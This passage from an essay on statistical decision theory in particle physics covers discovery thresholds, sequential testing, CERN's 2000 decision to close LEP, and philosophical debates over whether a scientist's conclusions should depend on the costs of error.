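| **Claim a discovery** | A | 0 |
| **Wait for more data** | c | c |
| **Stop without a claim** | 0 | B |

Lyons's table of possible outcomes has a similar entry in words, which describes making no choice as a "loss of efficiency" under either hypothesis. Here c includes the cost of running the experiment longer, the harm from the delay, and the expected cost of any later error.

If p is the posterior probability of H1, waiting costs less than stopping when c < Bp, and less than claiming when c < A(1 − p). This divides the possible values of p into three zones:

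stop without a claim when p < c/B

wait when p is between c/B and 1 − c/A

claim a discovery when p > 1 − c/A

In the earlier worked example, the prior probability of H1 was 1%, the expected signal was 5 sigma, A was 100 and B was 1. If waiting costs 0.1, the physicist should stop without claiming a discovery when p is below 10%, and claim one when p is above 99.9%. These boundaries correspond to measurements of 2.98 and 4.80 sigma. When she had to decide immediately, her threshold was 4.34 sigma, so at 4.5 sigma she would have claimed a discovery, with an expected cost of 0.45. Waiting reduces that cost to 0.1.

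If c is more than AB/(A + B), which is 0.99 here, the middle zone disappears and waiting is never the best action, however uncertain she is.

### What is another run worth?

Suppose p is 0.9. Claiming a discovery has an expected cost of 100 × 0.1 = 10, and staying silent has an expected cost of 0.9, so without more data she should stay silent. A further run that revealed the truth with certainty would let her avoid both errors, reducing her expected cost from 0.9 to zero, so the run is worth up to 0.9 to her. The expected cost of 10 doesn't affect the run's value, because she would not have made the claim without more data.

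Real runs are less decisive. To value one, she works out what she would do after each possible result, averages the costs of those actions over the results, and subtracts the average from 0.9. Suppose the new run gives a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 under H0 or 3 under H1. Her odds are already 9 to 1 in favour of H1 and she needs 100 to 1, so the new data must have a likelihood ratio above 11.1. That requires a measurement above 2.30. If there is no particle, she will exceed this threshold 1.1% of the time, and if there is one, she will fall short 24% of the time. Her expected cost with the new run is therefore

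0.1 × 100 × 0.011 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.24 ≈ 0.33

and the run is worth about 0.58. The same calculation for other runs gives:

| Expected signal in the new run (sigma) | Value of the run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| Perfectly decisive | 0.90 |

A one-sigma run is nearly worthless because it has less than a 3% chance of changing her decision. It would still make her estimate of p slightly more accurate, but this doesn't reduce her costs unless she acts differently.

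### Wald's sequential test

The physicist can decide during a run whether to stop or take more data. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain complained to statisticians at Columbia University that their standard test of two shell designs required a fixed number of firings, when an experienced officer could often see the answer much sooner. Wald's solution was the sequential probability ratio test, in which the researcher updates the likelihood ratio after every observation. She claims H1 if the ratio rises to an upper boundary U, accepts H0 if it falls to a lower boundary L, and otherwise takes another observation.

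The boundaries limit the error rates. Any series of results that ends at U is at least U times as probable under H1 as under H0. The probabilities of all such series under H1 can't add up to more than 1, so under H0 they can't add up to more than 1/U. Alpha is therefore at most 1/U, and by the same argument beta is at most L.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether H0 or H1 is true. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, calls the result unexpectedly strong, since one might expect that a test could save observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other.

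In the worked example, a single look at the full data with a threshold of 4.34 sigma gave an alpha of 7 in a million and a beta of 25%. If the physicist could monitor the data continuously, a sequential test with the same error rates would need on average only 11% of the data if there were no particle, and 66% if there were one. An unlucky search could still last longer than the original run.

For a given prior, boundaries on the likelihood ratio are also boundaries on the posterior probability, here 0.26% and 99.9%. Wald's test therefore reapplies a three-zone rule after each observation. If every observation has a cost, the physicist can set the boundaries by comparing the cost of stopping now with the cost of one more observation plus the expected cost of acting optimally afterwards. The lecture notes point out that the cost of earlier observations is already lost, so it should not affect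 whether she takes another.

The theorem requires two simple hypotheses and independent observations that all follow the same distribution. A search for a particle of unknown mass and signal strength does not satisfy the first condition.

### Looking more than once

Checking the data repeatedly against a fixed p-value threshold raises the chance of a false rejection. Suppose a researcher runs a two-sided test of a true H0 at the 5% level and stops as soon as the result is significant. If she looks after each of five equal batches of data, she has a 14% chance of rejecting H0. With 10 batches the chance is 19%, and if she never gave up she would be certain to reject it eventually. The same is true at five sigma, although the wait would usually be impractically long. The p-value is calculated as if she had always planned to stop when she did, so it leaves out her earlier chances to reject H0.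 To correct for this, clinical researchers often plan their looks in advance and require much stronger evidence at the early ones.

The posterior probability needs no such correction. The physicist's decision to stop depends only on data she has already seen, so it doesn't change how probable those data are under H1 relative to H0. In the worked example, she claims a discovery when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9,900. By Wald's bound, the chance that it ever exceeds this threshold under H0 is at most 1 in 9,900, however often she looks. In a million such searches with a 1% prior, 990,000 would have no particle to find, and at most 100 of those would ever produce a false claim. The other 10,000 would have a particle to find, and with unlimited data nearly all of them would produce a true claim. About 99% of the claims would therefore be correct, which matches the posterior probability at the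 threshold.

Frequentist critics answer that the promised 99% is an average over the prior, so a physicist with the wrong prior will not get it. They also care about the error rate when H0 is true, which could rise from 7 in a million to as much as 101 in a million if the physicist can check the data an unlimited number of times.

A wrong model causes more serious trouble. Suppose the data arrive in batches, and a particle would add an average of one sigma to each. No particle exists, but an overlooked fault adds 0.6 sigma to every batch. Since 0.6 is closer to 1 than to 0, each batch on average favours H1. The likelihood ratio will eventually pass any boundary, and the physicist will become almost certain that the particle exists.

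### The closure of LEP

In 2000 CERN had to decide how much longer to run its LEP collider to collect more data. LEP was due to close at the end of September so that engineers could use its tunnel for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), where ATLAS and CMS now operate. That summer LEP's operators pushed the collision energy above 206 GeV, just enough to produce a Higgs boson of about 115 GeV. ALEPH, one of LEP's four detectors, began to record events that looked like one. Data from the other three did not support this signal, and CERN extended the run by a month, which CERN Courier described as the longest extension that the LHC schedule allowed.

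On 3 November the four teams presented their combined results. The excess fitted a Higgs boson of 115 GeV, and its significance had grown from 2.2 to 2.9 sigma. (LEP's physicists used a slightly different sigma scale, so the p-value of 0.42% is 2.6 sigma counting one tail.) The teams asked for another six months of data in 2001.

CERN's *Minutes of the 56th meeting* (2000) record how the committee overseeing the experiments reacted. Its members worried that the mass plot showed no clear excess, that some events had changed as the teams improved their calibrations, and that one important new event might disappear. But they noted that candidates had now appeared in more than one detector, and they knew of no fault that could explain the excess. They put the chance of a Higgs boson near 115 GeV at "50/50", a kind of posterior probability that particle physicists rarely state.

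The committee expected the extra run to raise the significance to 5.3 sigma if the particle's mass was 115 GeV, but only to 4.3 sigma if it was 116 GeV. It estimated a 20% chance that the particle, if real, was too heavy for the run to establish a discovery. The committee thought an extension was justified considering only LEP and its operating costs, but it could not agree to recommend one because of the possible effect on the LHC.

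Luciano Maiani and Roger Cashmore, who were CERN's director-general and research director at the time, recall in *Higgs10* (2022) that excavation for the LHC would soon reach LEP's tunnel. If LEP kept running, CERN would have to stop the work and pay penalties to contractors. They put the total cost at about 120 million Swiss francs and expected the LHC to be a year late. Others disputed the delay. Hellemans (2000), in *Linear colliders*, put it at a few months, and Physics World's *CERN split over collider closure* (2000) reports rumours that the LHC was going to be late anyway. The LHC's project leader rejected the rumours and saw a "serious chance" that its first physics run would slip from 2006 to 2007.

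Two more senior committees also failed to agree, and Maiani decided to close LEP. He had written on 4 November that ending up the following September with 3.5 to 4 sigma and a delayed LHC was "not very encouraging". According to Swissinfo, 1,400 people signed a document opposing the closure. CERN Courier's *The final curtain falls on LEP* (2001) reports that on 17 November a committee of CERN's member states backed Maiani "in the absence of a consensus to change the existing programme".

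### What CERN knew at the time

The committee's even odds were reasonable. An excess of 2.6 sigma makes the data at most about 33 times as probable with a Higgs boson as without one. Other evidence suggested a mass between about 108 and 196 GeV. If every mass in that range was equally likely, the prior probability that the mass lay in the 2.2 GeV around the excess was 2.5%. The excess could raise that to at most 46%. Indirect measurements favoured the lower masses, which would increase this figure somewhat.

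Because other machines would probably find the particle later, a miss at LEP would only have been a delay. The director of Fermilab, whose Tevatron collider was the main rival, expected to have five-sigma evidence by 2005 or 2006, about four years after a LEP discovery. Using the committee's probabilities and a one-year delay to the LHC, we can estimate what the extra run would have done to the date of the discovery:

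| Outcome of a 2001 run | Probability | Effect on the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson near 115 GeV, LEP discovers it | 40% | About four years earlier |
| Higgs boson near 115 GeV, LEP falls short | 10% | No change, the Tevatron finds it |
| No Higgs boson near 115 GeV | 50% | One year later, at the LHC |

On average, the run would have brought the discovery forward by 0.4 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.1 years. It would also have cost CERN 120 million francs and delayed everything else the LHC was going to study by a year. If the delay had been only three months, the average gain would have been about 1.5 years, and the other research would have been held up for much less time. The average gain also depends heavily on the committee's 50% estimate of the chance of a Higgs boson near 115 GeV. With a one-year delay, anyone who put that chance below about 24% would have expected the run to make the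 discovery later on average.

Closing LEP was therefore defensible, but the committee's figures did not make it the obvious choice. The outcome Maiani feared, a real particle whose signal stayed below five sigma, had a probability of only about 10%. The absence of a Higgs boson near 115 GeV was much more likely. Janot argued in *Higgs Searches at LEP and at the Tevatron* that the run would have been useful in that case too, because it would have shown the excess to be a fluctuation. It would have, but by the earlier reasoning that information had value only if someone would have acted on it, for example by planning the Tevatron's search differently. The Nobel laureate Sam Ting told Physics World that it was hard to object to the extension on economic grounds when LEP had already cost billions. But CERN could not recover that money whatever it decided, so the past spending was not a reason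 to spend more.

The excess shrank without new collisions. The teams had reviewed their analyses by July 2001, and *Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson at LEP* (2001) gives a p-value of 3.4%. Even at the best-fitting mass, the data were now only about four times as probable with a Higgs boson as without one. With the same 2.5% prior, the posterior would have been about 10%, too low to justify the run. The final analysis, *Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson at LEP* (2003), raised the p-value to 9%. Waiting for the review would have been cheaper than running LEP, but the LHC's contractors would still have had to stop work.

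In 2012 ATLAS and CMS found the Higgs boson at 125 GeV, well above LEP's limit of about 116 GeV, so the extra run could not have found it. CERN avoided a real loss, but that doesn't show the decision was good, because in November 2000 the committee thought the opposite outcome equally likely.

### Making no claim without accepting H0

CERN closed LEP without claiming that there was no Higgs boson at 115 GeV, and the final analysis excluded masses only up to 114.4 GeV. Yet the usual cost matrix labels the row for making no claim "Accept H0", as if the physicist had to believe one hypothesis or the other.

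Rice (2010), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formulation of Fisher's Approach to Testing*, drops this assumption. The statistician Ronald Fisher took a negative result to mean that nothing could be concluded. Although Fisher objected to treating scientific conclusions as decisions, Rice expresses this view as a decision between two actions, reporting an estimate of the effect or reporting nothing. Geneticists who scan the genome for links to a disease already work this way. They follow up the striking results and say nothing about the rest, rather than claiming that the other genes have no effect.

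Let θ be the true effect and θ0 the value that nobody would mind failing to report, usually zero. A researcher who reports an estimate d loses (θ − d)², because a poor estimate will require more work to correct. One who reports nothing loses γ(θ − θ0)², because a large effect has gone unreported. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the cost of staying silent about an effect relative to the cost of an equally large error in a report. (Rice scales both losses by a further constant, which doesn't change the decision.)

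If the researcher reports, her best estimate is the posterior mean, and her expected loss is the posterior variance V. If M is the distance from θ0 to the posterior mean, the expected loss from silence is γ(V + M²). She should therefore report when

M²/V ≥ (1 − γ)/γ

This is a familiar significance test, since M/√V is the number of posterior standard deviations between the estimate and θ0. A γ of about 0.21 gives a threshold of 1.96, the usual two-sided 5% level. A threshold of five requires a γ of 1/26, which means treating an error in a report as 26 times as bad as failing to report an effect of the same size.

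Rice's test does not require a positive prior probability for an effect of exactly zero, so it avoids the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. But if the effect is exactly zero, as particle physicists often believe, and γ stays fixed, a researcher who keeps testing as data accumulate will eventually report an effect.

Rice accepts that this loss function is wrong for someone who only wants to know whether θ equals θ0, and a physicist looking for a new particle is asking nearly that question. The physicist can still use A and B. Making no claim does not commit her to accepting H0, because denying that the particle exists is a separate action, as in the earlier matrix for discovery and exclusion.

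## Should a scientist's conclusion depend on costs at all?

Under the decision rule, the more harmful a physicist thinks false claims are, the higher the posterior probability she needs before she claims a discovery, even if the data stay the same. Many scientists would find this disturbing. Whether a particle exists doesn't depend on what its discoverers stand to lose, so these scientists would expect a scientific conclusion to depend only on the evidence.

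The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that it cannot. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, did not think it enough to point out that scientists choose which problems to study, or that they have human biases. Critics could reply that scientists choose their problems before the research begins, and that good scientists try to keep their biases out of it. ("Qua" means "in the role of".) Rudner wanted to show that scientific reasoning itself requires value judgements. His argument has four steps:

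1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

If all four are right, nobody can accept a hypothesis without making a value judgement. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when the evidence leaves room for doubt.

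Rudner compared two hypotheses, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. By the fourth step, the threshold for accepting either one is A/(A + B), where A is now the cost of wrongly passing a batch and B is the cost of wrongly scrapping one. If passing bad buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, an inspector should pass a batch when the probability that it is not defective is above 80%. If the ratio for the drug is 10,000, the threshold is 99.99%. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

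Rudner did not think scientists could become more objective by ignoring such value judgements. Scientists who make them out of habit, he argued, leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". Henschen writes in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* that the values at issue in this debate are non-scientific and include ideologies and material interests. That makes the conclusion radical, and several philosophers have tried to avoid it.

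### Reporting probabilities instead

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave it to other people to act on those probabilities.

Richard Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor has to decide whether to give it to children, and a vet whether to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch is 99.9% certain to be safe. If the vet thinks using a bad batch is 100 times as bad as withholding a good one, the vet should use it, but if the doctor thinks it is 10,000 times as bad, the doctor should not. A scientist who either accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe will therefore mislead one of them. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be too strict for everyone with less at stake.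 If the scientist reports the 99.9% probability instead, both can use it to decide.

This is a strong objection to Rudner's examples, which come from industrial quality control, where everyone knows what will happen to the batch. A scientific law has no single use. Neither did Rosenfeld's four-sigma bumps, which experimenters had good reason to publish and theorists had good reason to ignore. Cousins similarly argues that a particle physics paper should give its readers what they need to apply their own priors and costs.

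Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and even then the calculations would be hard. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, where books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability for each. Physicists can partly avoid the first difficulty by reporting likelihoods, which do not require a prior for the hypothesis, but this leaves more work for the reader.

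### Is assigning a probability also an acceptance?

Rudner had already answered this kind of objection. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 99% has accepted a second hypothesis, that the probability is 99%. This second hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must again judge whether the evidence for it is strong enough.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities, though he still considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. His reply works for beliefs, because someone can be 99% sure of something without first accepting a statement about how sure they are. It works less well for published numbers, because somebody has to decide which number to publish.

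Even so, reporting a wrong probability usually does less damage than wrongly accepting a hypothesis. Suppose a physicist reports a 99% probability that a new particle exists, when a better calculation would have given 98%. Only readers with a cost ratio between 49 and 99 will choose the wrong action. If she had announced that the particle exists, without giving a probability, readers with much higher ratios might also have been misled.

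In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise policymakers. Steele extends Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate, and strengthens his reply about probabilities by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. In particle physics, for example, a physicist may privately be 99.3% sure that a particle exists, but she has to choose between "evidence" and "observation" for the title of her paper.

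Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that scientists cannot keep values out of their reasoning. On her account, even early choices in an analysis, such as how to classify an ambiguous observation, carry a risk of error. Scientists make many such choices before they have a probability to report.

Suppose a physicist counts 150 events and has two defensible estimates of the background. If she expects 100 background events, the excess is 5 sigma. If she expects 110, it is only 3.8 sigma. Readers who apply their own costs to her result also rely on her choice of background estimate.

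Physicists can reduce this problem by showing how much their choices matter. In 2012 ATLAS and CMS each reported global significances for a wide and a narrow range of masses. Staley notes that ATLAS's "narrow" range ran from 110 to 150 GeV and gave 5.3 sigma, while CMS's "wide" range ran only from 110 to 145 GeV and gave 4.5 sigma. Readers could see that the result did not depend much on the range, and could use the range they thought relevant. Both teams also chose their selection criteria blind.

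No team can report every combination of choices, so Douglas's argument does show that a published probability contains some judgement. But that doesn't mean physicists should make each choice by considering its consequences. If a physicist picks the higher background because a false claim would be embarrassing, a cautious reader will unknowingly count the cost of a false claim a second time.

### Truth and information

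The philosopher Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses and that doing so involves values, but he thought those values could be scientific. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, he examined the view that accepting a hypothesis just means acting on it in pursuit of some objective. He argued that scientists can instead seek the truth, and that the seriousness of an error can depend on that aim alone.

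Levi later turned this into a decision theory, which Seidenfeld summarises in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*. The scientist begins with a question that has k possible answers. She can accept one answer or leave several open, and the value of what she accepts depends on whether it is true and how much it rules out. This value is called epistemic utility because it measures only success in gaining knowledge.

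Suppose she gives a weight of 1 to truth and a weight of b to information, and counts each answer she rules out as 1/k of the information available. Keeping an answer open adds its probability to her chance of being right but costs her b/k in information. She should therefore

reject an answer when its probability < b/k

Levi called b an index of boldness. It runs from 0, for someone who never rules anything out, to 1. It cannot exceed 1 because he required any true answer to be better than any false one, however informative the false one is.

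If H0 and H1 are the only possible answers, the physicist rejects H0 when its probability is below b/2. This is the earlier threshold with a cost ratio of 2/b − 1. A boldness of b = 0.02 gives a threshold of 1% and a cost ratio of 99, the same as for someone who thinks a false press release is 99 times as bad as a missed one. The calculation is the same whether the ratio comes from fear of embarrassment or, as Levi argues it can, from a dislike of error.

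His rule also depends on how the scientist divides the question. If she asks which of 48 masses the particle has, if any, there are 49 possible answers, including H0. With the same boldness, she rejects H0 only when its probability is below 0.04%. Ruling out one answer in 49 gives her less information than ruling out one in two, so she accepts less risk of error to do it.

The rule can even lead her to accept something improbable. Suppose her boldness, b, is 1, and one of the 49 answers has a probability of 3% while the other 48 have 2.02% each. Those 48 fall just below the threshold of 2.04%, so she rejects them all and accepts an answer that is 97% likely to be wrong. A slightly lower b would prevent this, but Levi's two aims do not determine a sensible value for b, and the rule needs one.

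Practical costs may also be harder to keep out than Levi hoped. On his later account, someone who accepts an answer stops treating its falsehood as a serious possibility, in practical decisions as well as scientific ones, though she can change her mind later if she has good reason to. A doctor who accepted in this sense that a vaccine was safe would no longer weigh the risk to the children. Anyone who knows that others will rely on an accepted answer in this way has a practical reason to be less bold.

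### Conclusions and decisions

Statisticians had a similar dispute. In the 1950s Neyman held that accepting a hypothesis means choosing one action over another and doesn't require believing it. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), Fisher argued that significance tests in research were not an "acceptance procedure" leading to decisions in Wald's sense. He objected to phrases such as "repeated sampling from the same population". The phrase fits a factory that samples one similar batch after another, but not a discovery such as the Higgs boson, which happens once.

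Drawing on an observation he credited to the statistician G. A. Barnard, Fisher said the dispute began when Neyman reinterpreted significance tests in these industrial terms. Pearson (1955) replied in *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality* that no Russian ideas about five-year plans had descended on Britain, and that the "original heresy" had been his own.

John Tukey, another statistician, drew the distinction more clearly in a dinner talk in 1955. *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022) summarises the published version. Making a decision means acting for the present as if something were true. People can act on incompatible assumptions at the same time, for instance by booking a holiday three months ahead and buying life insurance in case they die tomorrow. A conclusion is a statement that scientists add to a shared body of knowledge and accept "unless and until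 unusually strong evidence to the contrary arises". They should reach it without considering its consequences.

Lakens gives the example of a researcher who drops an idea after one disappointing study with 80% power. The chance of having missed a real effect may be as high as 20%, but a researcher with plenty of other ideas may not mind. Having other ideas to test is a reasonable basis for deciding how to spend the next year, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that the effect does not exist.

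Tukey wanted conclusions mainly for a social reason. Scientists are too numerous and scattered to meet and agree on what to do, so they tell each other what they have established. This answers part of Jeffrey's case, because a physicist who had to keep a probability for every earlier result, and recalculate them all whenever one changed, could hardly begin a new experiment.

But Tukey also wanted error rates to be "suitably low" before anyone drew a conclusion, and somebody has to decide what is suitable. Suppose a field tests 10,000 effects that do not exist. With an alpha of 5%, it will add about 500 false statements to its body of knowledge. At five sigma it will almost certainly add none, but it will miss many more real effects. Whether 500 is too many depends on how much later work will rely on them. Tukey's scientists can ignore the consequences of each conclusion only because their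 field already has a standard, which it either chose by considering the consequences or inherited without considering them.

In *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, Esarey (2013) finds the distinction between conclusions and decisions clear enough as a description, but not for researchers to choose a method by it. Lakens accepts that the two overlap. Researchers would like to build only on established findings, but often have to decide that an uncertain one is worth building on.

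### Testing as a way of learning

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends error rates as a measure of how well an experiment can expose a mistake, not as a way to limit costs. In *Why Pearson Rejected the Neyman-Pearson (Behavioristic) Philosophy* (1996), she argues that scientists find Neyman's methods useful for learning from a particular experiment, and that his talk of actions hides this. If an experiment would very probably have revealed a particular error but did not, scientists have evidence that the error is absent.

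*Experimental Flukes and Statistical Modeling in the Higgs Discovery* applies this to the Higgs boson. The detectors at CERN record far more collisions than anyone can analyse, so automatic triggers throw away 99.99% of the data. When physicists design a trigger, they care about how often it will keep useful collisions in the long run, so Neyman's view fits well. But when they ask whether the bump at 125 GeV is a particle, they want to know how well they have tested that claim. A background fluctuation would almost never produce five sigma, so a claim that meets that threshold has survived a severe test.

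O'Hagan asked what could justify a requirement as extreme as five sigma. Mayo answered that physicists had seen too many bumps disappear and wanted to test the claim severely before announcing it. This explains why a low alpha matters even in an experiment that nobody repeats, but not why five sigma is severe enough and four is not. Mayo also says that too strict a standard would sacrifice power and that the right balance depends on the context. The costs of false and missed discoveries are an obvious part of that context.

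A hypothesis that passes a severe test can still be improbable if the base rate is low enough. Mayo would object to reading an error rate as a degree of belief, since she wants it to measure the quality of the test. Someone deciding how to act on a result also needs a degree of belief in the hypothesis.

### Whose risks did five sigma manage?

According to Staley's 2017 study of the Higgs announcement, the p-value showed that the data did not fit the background alone, while the five-sigma threshold reflected the consequences of a mistaken or correct announcement.

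The two jobs are easy to confuse if we treat a discovery as simply a high degree of belief. Before 2012, many physicists were already confident that the Higgs boson existed. Suppose one of them had been 99.95% sure and thought a false claim 1,000 times as bad as a missed one. The threshold for that cost ratio is 99.9%, so under the decision rule she should have claimed a discovery before the collider had been switched on. This is absurd because, as Staley argues, claiming a discovery means claiming to have new evidence that would be unexpected if the phenomenon did not exist. She had no such evidence, so her claim would have been false even if the particle was real.

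Physicists required this kind of evidence long before they routinely calculated p-values. In 1933 Carl Anderson announced the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, based on a photograph of a single curved track. He had to rule out the possibility that it was two ordinary electron tracks that happened to line up. Sharp tracks of that kind appeared in about one photograph in 500, so Staley estimates that two would appear together in about four photographs per million. Anderson had 1,300 photographs, so the chance of at least one such pair was about 0.5%, even without requiring the tracks to line up. This calculation doesn't take into account what Anderson would lose if he were wrong.

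In 2012, by contrast, each collaboration had to decide whether to submit a paper saying it had observed a new particle, and CERN's director-general, Rolf Heuer, had to decide what to announce to the public. Staley points out that data affect scientific knowledge only through such decisions about what to report, how and when. He divides the consequences of these decisions into two groups.

A false claim to have discovered the Higgs boson would have misdirected later research. Once ATLAS and CMS had announced the particle, they could stop ruling out possible masses and start measuring its properties. Other physicists could use its existence as a premise, and anyone who refused to accept it had to explain why.

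Other consequences concerned the field's reputation. Cousins told Staley that CERN had been under intense public attention since 2008, at a time when some people were sceptical of scientific claims, and that a mistaken announcement would have increased that scepticism. Staley considers these consequences more speculative. The ATLAS paper did not discuss them, and most of his evidence comes from physicists speaking afterwards.

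His evidence shows that physicists had the consequences in mind, but not that the consequences determined the threshold. Five sigma had been the convention since the 1990s, so nobody worked it out from the costs of a false Higgs discovery. Those costs better explain why ATLAS and CMS kept to it in 2012. Both also limited their claims, announcing a new particle and saying only that it was consistent with the Higgs boson.

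### Believing, announcing and spending

Much of the disagreement comes from using "accept" for three different acts. A physicist can believe that a particle exists, announce that it exists, or spend money on the assumption that it does.

Jeffrey's view is the best account of belief. A physicist who is 99.5% sure that a particle exists does not need a threshold, and costs give her no reason to change that probability. Learning that her laboratory would close if the particle did not exist would give her good reason to check her cables again, but no reason to think the particle less likely. She may still want to treat the question as settled so she can move on to the next one. She needs something like Levi's rule to do that, with a degree of boldness that reflects how much she minds being wrong.

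An announcement is an action, so Rudner's argument applies to it directly. The people who make it can foresee at least some of its effects and are responsible for them. But Tukey was right that it is also a message, and its readers have to know what it means. If one team used a cost ratio of 10 and another used 1,000, the first would claim a discovery at a probability of 91% and the second at 99.9%. Readers could not interpret the word "discovery" without knowing each team's cost ratio. Physicists therefore have good reason to consider costs collectively when they set a common standard, and to hold individual teams to it, even though that standard will be too strict for some searches and too lax for others.

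The decision rule best fits decisions about spending money, where the costs belong to whoever is spending. Suppose again that the probability that the particle exists is 99.5%. A student is considering a month's work on how to measure its properties, and thinks that missing a head start would be twice as bad as wasting the month. The student needs a probability of only 33%, and could have begun long before any announcement. A government that considers building an unnecessary accelerator 500 times as bad as delaying a useful one needs 99.8%, so it should wait for more data even if the discovery is already official. Neither can decide from the word "discovery" alone, because it covers both 99.5% and 99.9%.

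## What can be done when the costs cannot be agreed?

The simplest response to a disagreement about costs is to leave them to the reader, as Jeffrey wanted. The physicist reports her posterior odds for H1, and each reader compares them with their own value of A/B.

### The break-even ratio

The posterior odds then give the break-even cost ratio, at which claiming and not claiming a discovery have the same expected cost. In the normal example with a 1% prior, a measurement of 4 gives posterior odds of about 18 to 1. A reader would claim a discovery if they thought a false discovery was 10 times as bad as a missed one, but not if they thought it was 100 times as bad.

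Readers may have different priors too, so the physicist can give the break-even ratio for several:

| x | Likelihood ratio | Break-even ratio if P(H1) = 10% | If P(H1) = 1% | If P(H1) = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 200 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 268,000 | 30,000 | 2,700 | 270 |
| 6 | 40 million | 4.4 million | 400,000 | 40,000 |

Readers can work out such a table themselves if the experiment publishes its likelihoods, and Dorigo notes that some experiments have started to do this.

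The table assumes that everyone accepts the same H1. If the signal strength is unknown, the ratio also depends on the width of the prior on that strength. Cousins notes that this can surprise people, because the Bayes factor is often introduced as the number that multiplies the prior odds, so it seems not to depend on prior beliefs. A possible fault in the apparatus also limits how high the break-even ratio can be, as it did for the posterior probability.

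The break-even ratio also doesn't determine what the collaboration should announce. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, considered a similar reform, in which physicists would drop the threshold and just quote their p-values. The difference between 4.9 and 5.0 sigma would then matter much less, and the difference between 5 and 8 sigma would be obvious. But he suspected that physicists would still want a fixed criterion for calling a result a discovery.

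### When everyone would decide the same way

People with different cost ratios can still agree on a decision if the evidence is strong or weak enough. Suppose the members of a collaboration have cost ratios from 10 to 1,000 and priors from 0.1% to 10%. The easiest member to convince needs a likelihood ratio of 10 × 9 = 90, or 3.40 sigma. The hardest needs 1,000 × 999, about a million, or 5.26 sigma. All the members would therefore agree not to claim a discovery below 3.40 sigma and to claim one above 5.26 sigma. At 5 sigma most would claim a discovery, but a member with a prior of 0.1% would refuse if their cost ratio was above 270.

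If there is no particle, the collaboration's members will almost always agree, because x exceeds 3.40 only once in 3,000 experiments. If there is one, x will fall in the disputed region 55% of the time. With about two and a half times as much data, the expected signal would rise from 5 to 8 sigma, and the members would disagree about a real particle only about 1% of the time. When physicists can wait, they may find it easier to settle the argument by taking more data than by discussing costs.

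With this approach, the members argue about which cost ratios and priors are reasonable instead of about a single cost ratio. Adding a sceptic can widen the disputed region but cannot narrow it. If one member with a cost ratio of 1,000 gave the particle a one-in-a-million chance, the upper edge would move to 6.64 sigma. Disagreement about H1 also widens the region. If the signal strength is unknown and the members' ranges for it run from 10 to 1,000 times the measurement error, the original region grows to between 3.43 and 6.29 sigma.

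### Minimax

Wald's decision theory includes a rule that requires costs but no prior. For any threshold, the expected cost is A × alpha if H0 is true and B × beta if H1 is true. The minimax rule picks the threshold that makes the larger of these as small as possible. Raising the threshold lowers the first cost and raises the second, so the larger one is smallest when they are equal:

A × alpha = B × beta

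In the normal example with a cost ratio of 100, this happens at 3.31 sigma, more than a full sigma below the Bayes threshold of 4.34. The table compares them, with costs in units of B:

| Claim when x exceeds | Expected cost if there is no particle | Expected cost if there is one | Bayes risk with a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 (minimax) | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 4.34 (Bayes) | 0.0007 | 0.25 | 0.0033 |
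| Never claim | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |

The Bayes rule allows a high cost in the third column because it assigns that case a probability of only 1%. The minimax rule assigns no probabilities to the two cases and minimizes the larger of their costs. The likelihood ratio at 3.31 sigma is about 59, so a Bayesian would choose the same threshold only if she gave the particle a 63% chance of existing before seeing the data. A physicist who thinks the chance is 1% would have a lower expected cost if she never claimed a discovery than if she used the minimax rule. The minimax rule makes sense for somebody with no idea whether the particle exists, but it is reckless in a search for something far-fetched.

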